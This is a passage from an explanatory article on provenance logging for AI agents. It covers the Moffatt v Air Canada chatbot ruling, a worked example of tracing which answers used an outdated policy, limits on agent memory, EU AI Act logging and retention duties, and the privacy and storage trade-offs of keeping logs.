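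This is a hard case for provenance tracking because the link worked and led to the correct rule. The decision does not mention whether Moffatt opened it. Even a customer who did would have found two conflicting statements from the same company and no indication of which one applied. An employee who compared the answer with the page before the chatbot went live would have been much better placed to resolve the conflict, because the airline could find out which rule was right.

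The tribunal did not establish what kind of chatbot it was or where its answer came from, so the case is not evidence about how records mislead language models. As a small-claims decision, it also does not bind other courts. But its reasoning makes it risky for a company to use citations to pass responsibility to the reader. An employee responsible for the AI tool in Ali and colleagues' study reported telling coworkers that "the risk is on you". The tribunal's reasoning concerned customers rather than coworkers, and it did not let Air Canada put that risk on Moffatt.

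### Finding every affected decision

Correcting a record protects people who ask later, but it doesn't help those who have already received bad advice. Air Canada's representative told Moffatt that the company had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. The decision mentions no attempt to find other customers who had received the same answer.

A provenance log makes that search possible. One of the questions Souza and colleagues designed their model to answer is which later outputs a particular agent interaction affected. In the hotel example, the company could start from passage 3 of the 2022 policy and list every prompt that contained it after 1 February. Suppose there are 400. Reading the answers narrows them down:

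| Recommendations | Number |
|---|---|
| Concerned an earlier stay or another subject | 240 |
| Gave the correct limit of £150, because the prompt also contained the 2026 policy | 100 |
| Gave the wrong limit of £110 | 60 |

The company can then reopen 60 claims instead of going through every claim since February. But the list will miss employees who got the figure from a wiki page that repeats the old limit, from an agent's note that doesn't name its source, or from a colleague. Some people may have booked a worse hotel to stay under £110, and they have no underpaid claim to correct.

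Restricting what agents remember reduces the number of untraceable copies. LinkedIn's support agent carries no memory from one session to the next except what it needs for the current task. According to Wang and colleagues, anything it keeps longer has to pass an evaluation and become a versioned file. Staff can audit the file and restore the previous version if the new one causes problems.

### What EU law requires

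The European Union's AI Act requires logging for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI for certain sensitive uses, listed in Annex III, and AI in certain regulated products, covered by Annex I. An agent that helps managers evaluate employees could fall under Annex III, but one that looks up hotel limits normally would not.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database the system searched and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the article does not explicitly require a log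 of the passages an agent read or the version of each document.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act also places duties on organizations that use a high-risk system. They must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also ensure that any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. The Act defines input data broadly enough that it probably covers retrieved records. If so, this duty addresses flawed records more directly than the logging duty does, although it doesn't expressly require those records to be current.

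None of these duties applies yet. Partly because the technical standards were late, the EU postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems under Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I. Systems already in use on those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

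Logs kept for only six months may be gone before an investigation ends. Moffatt bought the tickets in November 2022, and the tribunal decided the case 15 months later, in February 2024. A company that deleted its logs after six months could lose the evidence it needs to defend itself or to find other people with the same complaint.

### Privacy, storage and permissions

Keeping logs for longer reduces employees' privacy. Employees ask a personnel assistant about illness, pregnancy, debt and disputes with their managers, and a full log records who asked what and when. EU privacy law bars organizations from keeping personal data longer than they need it, and it generally entitles people to a copy of the data about them. The privacy blog datenschutz-notizen describes the AI Act's six months as a baseline for retention schedules. A company that wants to keep logs for two years needs a reason,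 and it could reduce the intrusion by removing names once the period for complaints has passed.

Storing the logs is cheap for simple systems. A prompt with eight passages of 400 tokens takes about 13 kilobytes, so 10,000 questions a day produce about 47 gigabytes a year. An agent that calls the model 20 times for each question could produce nearly a terabyte a year. Keeping old versions of every document and index takes more space, and staff time to search the logs will often cost more than the storage.

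If a provenance log copies each passage the agent used, anyone who can read the log can read extracts from confidential files. If it stores only a link, the original file's permissions still apply, but an overseer without access can't finish the trace, and the link breaks if someone deletes the file. A reasonable compromise is to log each document's identifier, version and a digital fingerprint that reveals any later change, and keep the text in the records system under its usual permissions. Investigators could then request access to the files they need.
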